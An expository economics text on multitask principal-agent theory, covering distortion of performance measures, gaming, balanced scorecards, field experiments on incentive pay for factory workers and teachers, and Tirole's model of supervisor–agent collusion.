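In *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, Budde (2006) writes the surplus as a fraction whose numerator depends only on the distortion angle θ and whose denominator depends only on risk. He takes the expression for the surplus from a 1994 paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, and the cosine from Baker. Because the two factors multiply, a badly distorted measure yields little surplus even if it is perfectly precise.

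| Distortion angle θ | Share without risk | Share if rσ² = \|g\|² |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 50% |
| 15° | 93% | 47% |
| 30° | 75% | 38% |
| 45° | 50% | 25% |
| 60° | 25% | 13% |
| 90° | 0% | 0% |

Small distortions reduce the principal's surplus only slightly, but the loss grows quickly as the distortion increases. The principal gets 93% of the ideal surplus at 15° but only 25% at 60°.

Without risk, the best bonus rate is (|f|/|g|)cos θ. Gibbons calls the ratio of lengths "scaling" and the cosine "alignment". Scaling doesn't affect how good the measure is. If a firm records work in minutes instead of hours, g becomes 60 times longer, and the firm gets the same work by paying a sixtieth of the old rate per unit. The noise also grows 60 times, so the risk term stays the same. A low bonus rate may therefore mean only that the measure uses small units. The effect of risk depends on the signal-to-noise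 ratio, |g|²/σ², which compares how strongly effort moves the measure with how strongly luck does.

### A narrow measure against a broad one

Suppose a shop manager divides effort between selling (a₁) and training staff (a₂), and the owner values both equally, so f = (1, 1). The ideal efforts are (1, 1), which give a surplus of 1.

The owner can count the manager's own sales. This measure has no noise (σ² = 0) but responds to only one kind of effort, so g = (1, 0). The angle between g and f is 45°, so the measure yields 50% of the ideal surplus. The owner could instead use the shop's annual profit, which responds equally to both kinds of effort but also to the weather and the local economy. Here g = (1, 1), the angle is zero, and the measure yields a share 1/(1 + rσ²/2) of the ideal surplus.

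| Measure | rσ² | Bonus rate | Efforts (selling, training) | Value | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sales | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shop profit | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Shop profit | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Shop profit | 4 | 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The broad measure is better when rσ² is below 2. Above 2, sales is the better measure for the owner, even though the manager will then train nobody.

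Which performance measure is better depends on the agent's aversion to risk, r, as well as on the measures themselves. Two owners with the same records could rightly choose different measures if one employs a manager with no savings and the other contracts with a large company. Gibbons suggests that risk aversion may matter less between firms than for individuals. If so, supply contracts can make more use of broad, noisy measures than employment contracts can.

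In *The Use of Performance Measures in Incentive Contracting*, Baker also asks how much a firm should pay to develop a better measure. In the example, an owner who switched from paying on sales to paying on profit would gain 0.17 if rσ² = 1, so a profit measure is worth at most that much as a replacement. If rσ² = 4, profit has no value as a replacement for sales, though it may still be worth using alongside sales.

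### Why correlation is a poor test

A measure that has moved closely with value in the past can still create poor incentives. Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying this point and illustrates it with a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. The two may be highly correlated because booms and recessions affect both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects actions whose benefits come later. A manager paid on earnings would therefore ignore the long run, even if earnings had closely tracked the stock price.

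Two extreme cases show that the correlation between y and p is a poor guide to the measure's worth. If y = a₁ + ε and p = a₂ + ε, the correlation can be perfect because the same luck moves both quantities, yet paying on p rewards only work that has no value. If y = a₁ + a₂ + ε and p = a₁ + a₂ + φ, where φ is small and unrelated to ε, the correlation can be zero, but paying on p gets the principal nearly all of the ideal surplus.

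Records made under a fixed contract may contain almost no information about the angle θ, because in this model the agent chooses the same efforts every period and all the variation in the records is noise. To learn about θ, the principal would need to see how value and the measure both respond when the agent acts differently, for instance after a change in pay.

In Baker's 1992 model, it matters whether effort's effect on the measure is correlated with its effect on value. In the example with good and poor days, the best measure was the one that responded most to effort when effort was most valuable. Correlation between the levels of the measure and value is a less useful guide, because the levels can move together for many other reasons.

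### Gaming as a useless action that pays

The measure can also reward an action that adds nothing to value. Suppose y = a₁ and p = a₁ + a₂, so that f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The first action is real work, and the second might be padding a claim or relabelling old work as new.

The angle is 45°, as with the narrow measure, and the principal again gets half of the ideal surplus, but the best bonus rate is now 0.5 instead of 1. When the owner counted sales, all the effort that the bonus produced was worth having, and the loss came from the training that never happened. With padding, half of the agent's effort is wasted, and the principal pays for it indirectly, since the agent must earn enough to cover the effort. At a rate of 1, the agent would produce value of 1 at a cost of 1, leaving no surplus. Lowering the bonus rate therefore limits the damage from gaming, but it doesn't encourage the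 agent to do a task that the measure leaves out.

Gibbons describes Dun & Bradstreet, which sold credit reports by subscription. Its salespeople earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced millions of dollars in lawsuits alleging that its salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them larger subscriptions. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity*, Ederer and colleagues describe how some law schools rose in a published ranking by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised the median test score, and by creating jobs for their own graduates, which raised the employment figure.

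This sort of gaming can reduce value as well as waste effort, as the lost trust at Dun & Bradstreet shows. If each unit of the second action destroys as much value as a unit of real work creates, then f = (1, −1), which is at a right angle to g. The best bonus rate is then zero, because the deception cancels any gain from the extra work and the firm must still pay for both.

### What a second measure can repair

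With a single measure, the bonus rate changes how much the agent does but not the mix of tasks. A second measure with its own rate lets the principal change the mix.

Suppose the shop owner pays a rate n on sales and a rate m on profit. The manager's efforts are n + m on selling and m on training. Because the sales count carries no risk, the owner can use it to raise the total reward for selling to 1, and needs the profit bonus only to encourage training. The best rates are m = 1/(1 + rσ²) and n = 1 − m, which yield a share ½ + ½/(1 + rσ²) of the ideal surplus. When rσ² = 2, each measure alone yields 50% and the two together yield 67%. When rσ² = 4, profit alone yields only 33%, but adding it to sales still raises the share from 50% to 60%.

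In both cases the manager's bonus rate is higher on sales than on profit, although only profit is perfectly aligned with what the owner wants. Srikant Datar, Susan Kulp and Richard Lambert found in 2001 that an optimal contract need not put a high weight on a measure just because it is sensitive to effort and perfectly aligned. The right weight on a measure depends on which other measures the contract includes.

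Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, analyzes a risk-neutral agent with any number of performance measures. The principal can reward any weighted sum of the measures, and each weighted sum has its own effect vector. The best contract uses the weights that bring this vector as close as possible to f. If the columns of a matrix G are the effect vectors of the measures, those weights are (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀf, a formula Budde also takes from Feltham and Xie. The squared cosine of the angle that remains between this vector and f is again the share of the ideal surplus that the contract achieves, and Budde calls it the congruity index.

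Suppose there are three equally valuable tasks, so f = (1, 1, 1). If the measures have effects (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the combination closest to f is (1, 1, 0), and the principal gets 67%. If the second measure is instead (0, 1, 1), the two add up to exactly f, and the principal gets everything. To get everything, the principal needs measures that span its objective, meaning that some weighted sum of them has the same effects as f. This can take fewer measures than there are tasks.

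A measure can be useless alone but valuable in combination with another. If the principal in the padding example can also audit for padding, the audit gives a second measure, g = (0, 1). This measure is at a right angle to f, so a bonus based on it alone would not be worth paying. But subtracting it from the first measure leaves (1, 0), which is f. A repair shop could do this by paying mechanics for repairs and deducting those that an inspector finds needless, as long as the inspector is reliable.

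Budde applies the idea to the balanced scorecard, a management tool that combines financial measures with others such as customer satisfaction. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who developed it, were wary of turning a scorecard into a pay formula because they feared that a manager could earn a large bonus by doing very well on a few objectives and neglecting the rest. Budde defines a scorecard as balanced if any change in the agent's actions that moves one measure also moves another measure or the principal's value. He shows that if none of the measures duplicates the others, a linear contract on a balanced scorecard gives a risk-neutral agent ideal incentives. This result implies that Kaplan and Norton's fear has no theoretical basis if the firm chooses the right weights.

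That proviso is hard to meet. To know that a scorecard is balanced, the firm must know every action that could raise the score, including ones its managers haven't tried yet. To set the weights, it must know f. Budde also points out that every measure on a scorecard without duplicates has a nonzero weight in the best contract, so if a court can't verify one of them, a written contract based on the rest no longer gives ideal incentives. This is a risk for measures such as customer surveys, which have no accounting standards. If managers are risk-averse, adding measures has another drawback, since most bring new noise. In practice, firms do seem to use extra measures to balance the main one. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) reports that car dealerships do this, basing the main bonus on the best available measure.

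### When the angle misleads

The formula for the surplus share assumes that all tasks are equally difficult and that none makes another easier or harder. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, shows that among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the one with no distortion always gives the largest surplus if and only if both assumptions hold.

A bonus draws more effort into tasks the agent finds less burdensome. If the agent dislikes risk, the principal wants as much useful effort as possible for each unit of risk, so the best measure gives more weight to those tasks. An angle that compares only f and g does not reflect how burdensome each task is.

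Budde's 2006 paper gives an example with two tasks that are complements. Only the first is valuable to the principal, so f = (1, 0), but work on the second makes the first easier. One measure is perfectly aligned, with g = (1, 0) and a variance of 1. The other is g = (1, 1) with a variance of 2, so both have the same signal-to-noise ratio. The simple formula places the second measure at 45° from f and predicts that even a risk-neutral agent would produce only 50% of the ideal surplus. The true figure is 75%, because the agent ought to do some of the second task anyway. If the agent's risk aversion r is above 2, the distorted measure performs better than the aligned one.

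Schnedler and Budde both repair the framework by including the agent's costs. Schnedler adjusts the signal-to-noise ratio for these costs, after which the undistorted measure is best again. Budde combines the original tasks into new ones that do not interact. This restores the cosine formula, but at least one new task includes a negative amount of an original one, which is hard to interpret as a job anyone could do. The two-parameter description therefore still works in theory, but the principal can no longer get both parameters from the measure alone. The principal also has to know what the agent finds difficult, which is usually the agent's private information.

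If the agent is risk-neutral, a perfectly aligned measure remains ideal whatever the effort cost of each task. The objection therefore applies mainly when principals compare imperfect measures, as they usually must.

### Does risk really weaken incentives?

The best bonus rate falls as rσ² rises, so jobs with more uncertain results should have weaker bonuses. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviewed the studies that had tested this prediction. Of eleven studies on executives, three found the predicted relationship, three found the opposite, and five found none. All three studies of sharecroppers found that the farmer's share was larger where returns were more variable. Firms were also more likely to franchise a shop than to run it themselves when business was riskier, although franchisees have much stronger incentives than employed managers.

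Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty leads firms to delegate more decisions. He gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows Canada well, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, watches what the project manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves the decisions to the local manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit, because it has no better way to check whether those decisions were good. A researcher comparing the two would find stronger incentives in the riskier place.

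Distortion can reverse this. If Armenian accounts are easier to doctor, the profit measure becomes more distorted as the environment becomes more uncertain, and the company may again prefer a weak bonus. Prendergast therefore expects incentives to rise with risk only where good measures of output exist, as in farming and franchising. The mixed results for executives fit this, since measures of their performance are much easier to distort. But he devised the theory to explain these studies, so they are weak evidence for it.

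The formula describes how noise affects the best contract for a fixed set of tasks, while the studies in Prendergast's survey compare jobs in which the tasks and the agent's freedom probably differ as well. The survey therefore does not refute the formula, but it does mean that risk is a poor guide to where strong bonuses will be found. It does not affect the cost of distortion, which arises even when agents are risk-neutral, as Prendergast assumes in his own model.

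### Keeping the agent uncertain

In Baker's framework, the agent's dislike of risk is only a drawback, but Ederer and colleagues use it to reduce distortion. They study an agent with two tasks, where only the agent knows which one it finds easier. The principal wants reasonably balanced effort on both. If the agent knows the bonus rates in advance, it can concentrate on the easier task. No linear scheme with known rates can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if the principal offers a menu of contracts.

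The principal can instead write two pay formulas, each with a higher rate on a different task, and commit to choosing between them at random after the agent has done the work. An agent who has put all its effort into one task then faces a gamble between a high and a low payment, while one who has divided its effort evenly can expect about the same pay either way. A more risk-averse agent will therefore divide its effort more evenly.

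Jeremy Bentham used the idea long before the model existed, when he argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the syllabus an examination would cover. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in assessing British hospitals after some had gamed published lists of performance indicators.

Keeping the rates secret still exposes the agent to extra risk, and the principal has to pay for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some scheme with known rates is better if the agent has no private information, if it is not risk-averse enough to respond to secret rates by working on both tasks, or if the principal gains too little from balanced effort. Randomising the rates is better if, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task, or if it strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise. Randomising also requires a measure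 of each task, so it could not encourage training in the shop if the owner could count only sales.

### Hiring someone who cares about the other task

A principal can also choose an agent whose own preferences offset the distortion. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model a manager who divides a fixed budget between two goals, such as profit and the firm's environmental impact. As in Baker's 1992 model, the manager has private information about how the division will affect both true and measured results. The firm measures one goal well and the other badly.

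A strong bonus on the badly measured goal would encourage gaming, so the firm puts most of the bonus on the well-measured one. The manager then gives that goal too much of the budget. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the firm should hire someone who cares more about the badly measured goal than the firm does. This manager shifts some of the budget back to that goal, so the firm can raise the bonus on the well-measured goal and cut it further on the other. The home contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also did unmeasured work willingly, but the homeowner had to give up bonuses to keep that work getting done. Here the firm keeps a strong bonus and relies on the manager's bias to keep the badly measured goal funded.

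The manager's bias is most valuable when the manager's private information is important and the firm can measure one goal much better than the other. A manager who shares the firm's preferences is better if the manager has no private information, or if the measures are either perfect or useless. The contract alone can provide the right incentives when the measures are perfect. If they are useless, the firm has no reason to pay a bonus, so there is no distortion for the bias to offset.

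Some companies announce environmental goals but barely reward their executives for meeting them. One critic called this window dressing. Chaigneau and Sahuguet reply that it may be sensible if the firm has hired a chief executive who already cares about the environment. A firm that was only pretending would also pay very little for environmental results, so the pay contract alone cannot show whether a firm is sincere. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model also predicts that executives with stronger environmental commitments should have weaker environmental bonuses. Testing this would require evidence of what executives cared about before they were hired.

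## What field studies find when only some tasks are rewarded

If two tasks compete for an agent's effort, a bonus on one should reduce effort on the other. To test this, researchers must measure the unrewarded task, even though the model assumes that the principal cannot. Three randomised experiments did measure it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, paid Chinese factory workers for quantity and secretly checked quality. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied prizes for Kenyan teachers whose pupils did well in exams. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied bonuses for teachers in India.

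| Study | Sample | Rewarded work | Unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 126 workers in five Chinese firms | Output per hour: +16% | Defect rate: +72% |
| Glewwe and colleagues | 100 Kenyan schools, 50 with prizes | District exam scores: +0.14 SD in the second year | Scores on an unrewarded exam: −0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | 300 Indian schools, 200 with bonuses | Maths: +0.27 SD; language: +0.17 SD after two years | Science and social studies: significantly higher |

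Standard deviation (SD) measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Unrewarded work clearly suffered only in the Chinese factories.

### Quality that nobody checks

Hong and colleagues ran nine sessions in Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and fitting components into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every unit, to see how carefully the workers worked when they believed nobody would hold them responsible for quality.

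After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped. The bonus, about 40% of base pay, raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with encouragement alone.

The encouraging letter raised output by about 9% over the baseline and, in the main estimates, did not raise the defect rate, so workers could speed up somewhat without becoming careless. This suggests that the bonus increased defects by drawing attention away from quality. But the bonus also made people work faster than the letter did, so some of the extra defects may have come from speed alone.

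The direction of the effect on quality is more certain than its size. On average, workers made 1.2% of all possible defects in the control rounds and 1.6% in the bonus rounds, a rise of a third that narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 72.4% figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. A quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every observation. The resulting figure partly reflects how often workers went from no defects to some, so it isn't an ordinary percentage change. Hong and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on the number they added and that the qualitative conclusion is the same without logarithms.

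A bonus can also be worthwhile even if it lowers quality. Suppose a worker makes 100 units an hour, each with at most one defect. If output rises by 16% and the defect rate goes from 1.2% to 1.6%, the worker makes about 16 more units and 0.7 more defects an hour. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm loses only if a defect costs it more than about 25 units earn. A faulty alarm could cost that much, but a badly packed clock is less likely to.

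The effect of the bonus depended strongly on how the factory already paid its workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, it raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among those already on piece rates, it raised output by only 3.7% and had no significant effect on defects. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues again find a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat wages.

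Their explanation is that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit, so a further reward could not change their effort much. To derive this from the multitask model, they assume that the marginal cost of effort rises more and more steeply, which the basic model does not require. In the earlier teacher example, marginal cost rises at a constant rate, so adding 0.5 to the bonus rate takes 0.33 units of effort away from thinking skills whether the rate starts at 0 or at 0.5. The difference between the two groups therefore fits one version of the model but doesn't confirm the model in general. It may also have other causes, because the factories chose their own pay systems and the workers in the two groups did different jobs.

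Other studies suggest that neglect depends on whether anyone can see the unrewarded work. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John List in one of the same factories, which found that a bonus for quantity did not reduce quality when managers could observe it. They also cite an experiment in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, did not change. However, their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

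Hong and colleagues note that the windshield installers whose output rose under piece rates had to replace any defective windshield at their own cost. The firm therefore paid for quantity and, in effect, charged for poor quality, so its success is also weak evidence of what happens when a firm rewards quantity alone.

### Teaching that earned no bonus

The Kenyan programme ran in 1998 and 1999. A Dutch charity gave prizes such as suits and tea sets to the teachers of grades 4 to 8 in schools with the best or most improved results in district exams. The prizes were worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won. To discourage schools from pushing out weak pupils, the scoring formula gave a very low mark to anyone who missed the exam.

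By the second year, the programme schools scored 0.22 SD higher on this formula. About two-thirds of the gain came from persuading more enrolled pupils to sit the exam. Pupils who sat it scored 38 on average, while the formula credited absent pupils with about 13, so getting another pupil to sit the exam usually raised the school's score even if the pupil had learned nothing more. The rest of the gain came from better marks, probably due in part to exam technique. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, and headmasters reported more preparation sessions. In one school, teachers colluded with the outside exam monitors to help pupils cheat.

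Broader measures of teaching hardly changed. Teachers in ordinary schools were absent about 20% of the time. The prizes did not improve teachers' attendance, lead them to set more homework or reduce the number of pupils who dropped out. Scores did not rise on a separate exam that the charity set but did not reward. When the programme ended, the gain on the measure used to award prizes disappeared.

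This distortion is like the one in the padding example, where the measure rewards an action that adds little value. The unrewarded outcomes did not get significantly worse, so there is no evidence of neglect here. Glewwe and colleagues point out that these outcomes could have worsened if narrow and broad teaching were substitutes. The model would explain the lack of decline by the timing of the preparation sessions. Teachers usually held them in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so they did not have to replace lessons.

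However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out neglect. The 95% confidence interval for the unrewarded exam runs from a loss of about 0.14 SD to a gain of about 0.11 SD. A loss of 0.14 SD would be as large as the estimated gain on the rewarded exam. The difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant.

The Indian experiment covered a representative sample of government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. Teachers earned about $14 a year for each percentage point their pupils gained in maths and language, according to Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India*. In 100 schools the bonus depended on the whole school's results, in another 100 it depended on the results of each teacher's own pupils, and the last 100 had no bonus. The summary reports gains of 6 to 13 percentile points over two to three years across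 all four subjects tested, including science and social studies, which earned no bonus.

The same teacher usually taught a class all its subjects and could easily have moved time from science to maths, but the scores show no sign of harm to science. Pupils also did better on both conceptual and mechanical questions, which Muralidharan and Sundararaman take as evidence of real learning. Glewwe and colleagues are less sure, because some of the questions were multiple-choice and pupils may have carried over exam technique from the rewarded subjects.

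Another difficulty is that the multitask model predicts the teacher's effort, while the experiment measured what pupils learned. A child who reads better can learn more from a science textbook, so science scores could rise even if the teacher spent less time on science. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether the bonus drew effort away from unrewarded subjects.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a version of Baker's model to explain why the bonus does not necessarily reduce learning. A teacher divides time between good teaching and exam drill, and drill raises test scores more but adds less to learning. Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 to learning and an hour of drill adds 0.5. If the bonus leads the teacher to spend five hours on drill and none on good teaching, learning is 2.5. The bonus therefore reduces learning if the teacher would have done four hours of good teaching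 on a fixed salary, but increases it if the teacher would have done only two.

They give reasons to think that India is closer to the second case. A national study found that 25% of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching, so there was little voluntary effort for a bonus to divert. Drill may also be almost as useful as other teaching in a school system built around exams. The bonus did not improve attendance, but teachers who came to school taught more, and more effectively.

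The reason learning improved more broadly in India than in Kenya is less clear, but the form of the reward may matter more than its size. The average Indian bonus, 3% of annual salary, was about 36% of a month's pay, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. The Kenyan prizes depended on a whole school's rank, and teachers could easily improve the score by getting more pupils to sit the exam. In India, bonuses based on a teacher's own pupils raised scores by 0.28 SD after two years, compared with 0.15 SD for bonuses based on the whole school, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that weak group incentives may encourage easy ways to raise the score while strong individual ones encourage lasting learning, but they say that the two studies are not enough to establish this.

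Research from the United States contains several cases of narrow gains. A programme in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 SD on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. School districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests.

### How firms write their contracts

Researchers can also study contracts to see whether principals set bonuses as the model recommends. For *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, Michael Gibbs, Kenneth Merchant and two colleagues surveyed managers at American car dealerships and received replies from 326 of the 1,203 they approached. Managers used five-point scales to rate each measure that determined their bonuses, usually some form of profit, on how much it depended on factors outside their control, whether it encouraged cooperation and how much it tempted them to manipulate it.

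Bonuses tied to better performance measures were larger. Other things being equal, a bonus was about $8,000 larger when its measure scored one point better on outside factors, about $11,000 larger for a point on cooperation, and about $9,000 larger for a point on manipulation. Among managers who received one, the main bonus averaged $54,000 for managers of new-car sales and $131,000 for general managers.

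None of the dealerships based a formula bonus on customer satisfaction. They used discretionary bonuses to encourage attention to customers. Dealerships that put more emphasis on customer service paid smaller formula bonuses. Formula bonuses were also smaller in service departments, where much of the work is hard to count. Both patterns fit the multitask model, in which weaker formula incentives are better when important work goes unmeasured.

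Contrary to one prediction, bonuses were not smaller for measures that made managers focus on the short term. The 2004 version of *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* had found that they were smaller, and that the risk of manipulation had no significant effect. That version looked only at each manager's largest bonus, while the later one combined up to three. The findings on short-term focus and manipulation are therefore fragile, but the finding on cooperation appears in both versions.

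A weakness in the survey also affects all these results. Gibbs and colleagues could not compare bonus rates across dealerships, so they used bonus size instead, and the managers who earned the bonuses also rated the measures. A manager who has just received a large bonus may rate the measure behind it more favorably.

When performance is hard to measure, firms can also respond by hiring employees instead of independent contractors. In 1984, Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that makers of electronic components were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual performance was hard to evaluate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this, because a salaried employee has less reason to neglect work that nobody measures. But Anderson and Schmittlein were testing transaction cost economics, which makes the same prediction, so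 we can't use their finding to decide between the two theories.

Restaurant chains also give franchisees, who keep the profit left after paying royalties, much stronger incentives than they give the managers of company-owned restaurants, although the two do much the same work. This gap fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of asset ownership, since only the franchisee loses money if the restaurant's future value falls. However, chains choose which restaurants to franchise, and franchisees may differ from employed managers in other ways, so the gap does not show that the account is correct.

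### What would count against the model

If a bonus leaves unrewarded work unchanged, that is evidence against the model only when four conditions hold. The tasks must compete for effort, and the agent must have done some of the unrewarded work willingly before the bonus. Nobody who can later reward or punish the agent must be able to observe that work. The bonus must also be large enough to change what the agent does. The case of the piece-rate workers in China doesn't meet the last condition, because the bonus hardly raised their output. The teachers in Kenya and India probably had enough spare time to do more of one task without doing less of another.

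These conditions make the model's prediction impossible to refute if researchers conclude that two tasks do not compete simply because performance fell on neither. Researchers need separate evidence on whether effort on one task makes effort on the other harder for the agent.

An experiment could test the model by rewarding each task in turn. In the model, the agent equates each task's marginal cost with its bonus rate. A small increase in the rate on task 1 therefore changes effort on task 2 by −C₁₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²) per unit of increase, and raising the rate on task 2 has the same effect on task 1. With the teacher's costs from the earlier example, a bonus of 1 on basic skills reduces the teaching of thinking by 0.67, so a bonus of 1 on thinking should reduce the teaching of basic skills by 0.67. A clear difference between the two effects would count against the model, whether the tasks were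 substitutes or complements. None of the three experiments tested this, because each rewarded only one side of the work.

Conditions in the Chinese factories were closest to those the model assumes, and the workers on flat wages behaved as it predicts. The Indian results came nearest to contradicting the model, because the same teachers taught both the rewarded and the unrewarded subjects. But the teachers' spare time and the benefits of better reading could explain those results within the model.

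The evidence gives less support to the stricter version of the model behind the home contractor result, in which any bonus on one task leads the agent to abandon the other. The Chinese workers still avoided more than 98% of possible defects during the bonus rounds, and the Kenyan teachers kept setting homework. Careful work may need little attention in a simple packing job, but the teachers' behaviour is harder to explain that way. For jobs like these, the general model, which usually recommends a reduced bonus instead of none, is a better guide.

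## How a supervisor and an agent can collude against the principal

The multitask models take the performance measure as given, but someone has to do the measuring, and the agent may be able to bribe that person to report a better result. For example, a repair shop gains nothing by docking its mechanics' pay for needless repairs if the mechanics can bribe the inspector.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) added a supervisor to the principal-agent model. In one of its examples, a foreman supervises a worker for a manager, and in another, a maître d' supervises a waiter for a restaurant owner. The agent does the productive work, and the supervisor's main job is to find out what the principal cannot see about that work. Tirole published the best-known version of the model in 1986, and later research on collusion in hierarchies builds on it.

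### Evidence that the supervisor can hide

As in the one-task model, output is effort plus something the agent does not control:

y = a + k

The variable k measures how favourable conditions are and is either high or low. The agent sees k before choosing its effort a, unlike in the one-task model, where luck came after the agent had acted. The principal sees only y, so it cannot tell high effort in poor conditions from low effort in good ones.

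The supervisor does not see the agent's effort, but it sometimes finds evidence of the conditions. Tirole assumes that this evidence is "hard", meaning that the supervisor can show it or hide it but cannot forge it. A supervisor without evidence can only report that it found nothing. There are four possible situations:

| Conditions | What the supervisor finds | What it can report | Report the agent prefers |
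|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Proof of poor conditions | The proof, or nothing | The proof |
| Poor | Nothing | Nothing | No choice |
| Good | Nothing | Nothing | No choice |
| Good | Proof of good conditions | The proof, or nothing | Nothing |

The principal first offers contracts to the supervisor and the agent. They can then make a side contract, in which the agent promises the supervisor a payment that depends on what the supervisor reports. The principal cannot observe this side contract, and Tirole assumes that both parties keep to it. Next, the agent learns the conditions and whether the supervisor has found proof. The agent then works and produces output, the supervisor reports, and the principal pays both of them based on the output and the report.

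### What an honest supervisor is worth

Suppose each unit of output is worth 16 to the principal and effort a costs the agent 2a². Conditions are equally likely to be good, which adds one unit to output, or poor, which adds none. The agent is indifferent to risk but will work only if its pay covers the cost of its effort in either case. The same conflict arises in Tirole's model, where the agent dislikes risk. The ideal effort is 4, because at that level a little more effort would cost as much as the extra output is worth.

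If the principal could see the conditions, it would pay 32 for an effort of 4. Without a supervisor, it has to rely on output. Suppose it offers 32 for an output of 4, which an agent in poor conditions can produce with the ideal effort of 4. An agent in good conditions could produce the same output with an effort of 3, which costs it only 18, and keep the remaining 14. To get an output of 5 from this agent, the principal must therefore pay it at least 14 more than its costs, and this surplus is the agent's information rent.

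The principal can reduce the rent by asking for less output in poor conditions. If it asks for 3 and pays 18, an agent that pretends conditions are poor gains only 10. The principal loses 2 in poor conditions and saves 4 in good ones. This is the best it can do, and its average profit is 34.

Adding an honest supervisor who finds proof half the time raises average profit to 37, before the supervisor's salary. Proof of good conditions lets the principal ask for an output of 5 and pay only 32, with no rent. If the supervisor proves that conditions are poor, the principal knows the agent is not pretending and can ask for the ideal effort of 4 instead of 3.

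An honest supervisor needs only a fixed salary, under which it gains nothing by lying and bears no risk. The principal then does almost as well as if it supervised the agent itself.

### Why a fixed salary fails

When the supervisor has proof that conditions are good, its salary is the same whatever it reports, but the agent loses its rent of 10 if the supervisor reports the proof. If the agent pays the supervisor any bribe below 10 to hide the proof, both are better off. The principal then pays the supervisor's salary but never gets the report that would let it pay the agent less.

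To prevent this, the contract must satisfy what Tirole calls coalition incentive constraints. Whenever the supervisor has proof, the two must together earn at least as much by revealing it as by hiding it. They must also not be able to earn more together by having the agent produce the output that the principal expects in different conditions. Only their joint income (their combined pay minus the agent's cost of effort) matters, because they can divide it in any way with a side payment.

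The principal can respond by paying the supervisor for proof of good conditions, or by reducing the agent's rent so that the agent and supervisor gain less from hiding that proof. Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that the best contract does some of both. The table shows the results in the example, assuming that side payments reach the supervisor in full and that the principal cannot recover the rewards by cutting the supervisor's salary.

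| Arrangement | Effort in poor conditions without proof | Agent's rent when nobody reports | Average profit before supervisor's salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 3 | 10 | 34 |
| Honest supervisor | 3 | 10 | 37 |
| Supervisor takes bribes, contract unchanged | 3 | 10 | 34.5 |
| Supervisor would take bribes, best contract | 2 | 6 | 35 |

The possibility of collusion reduces the supervisor's value to the principal from 3 to 1. It also leads the principal to require even less of the agent in the contract when conditions are poor and the supervisor provides no proof, so that the agent gains less from the supervisor's silence.

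### The supervisor as the agent's advocate

Even a supervisor who can be bribed is worth something in the example, because it still reports proof of poor conditions. Tirole describes this as acting as the agent's advocate. In his model, the agent accepts its contract before it knows the conditions, and the principal keeps its payoff low when it claims without proof that conditions are poor, so as to discourage false claims. Proof removes the need for this, so the agent wants the supervisor to report it. (In the numerical example the agent breaks even either way, and a token payment is enough to make the report worthwhile.)

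Tirole also shows that the principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts, under which the supervisor and agent cannot gain from a side contract. Suppose a contract would lead the agent to pay the supervisor 6 to hide some proof. The principal could instead pay the supervisor 6 for the proof and lower the agent's pay by 6. The supervisor and agent end up with the same incomes, and the principal receives the proof while paying the same total.

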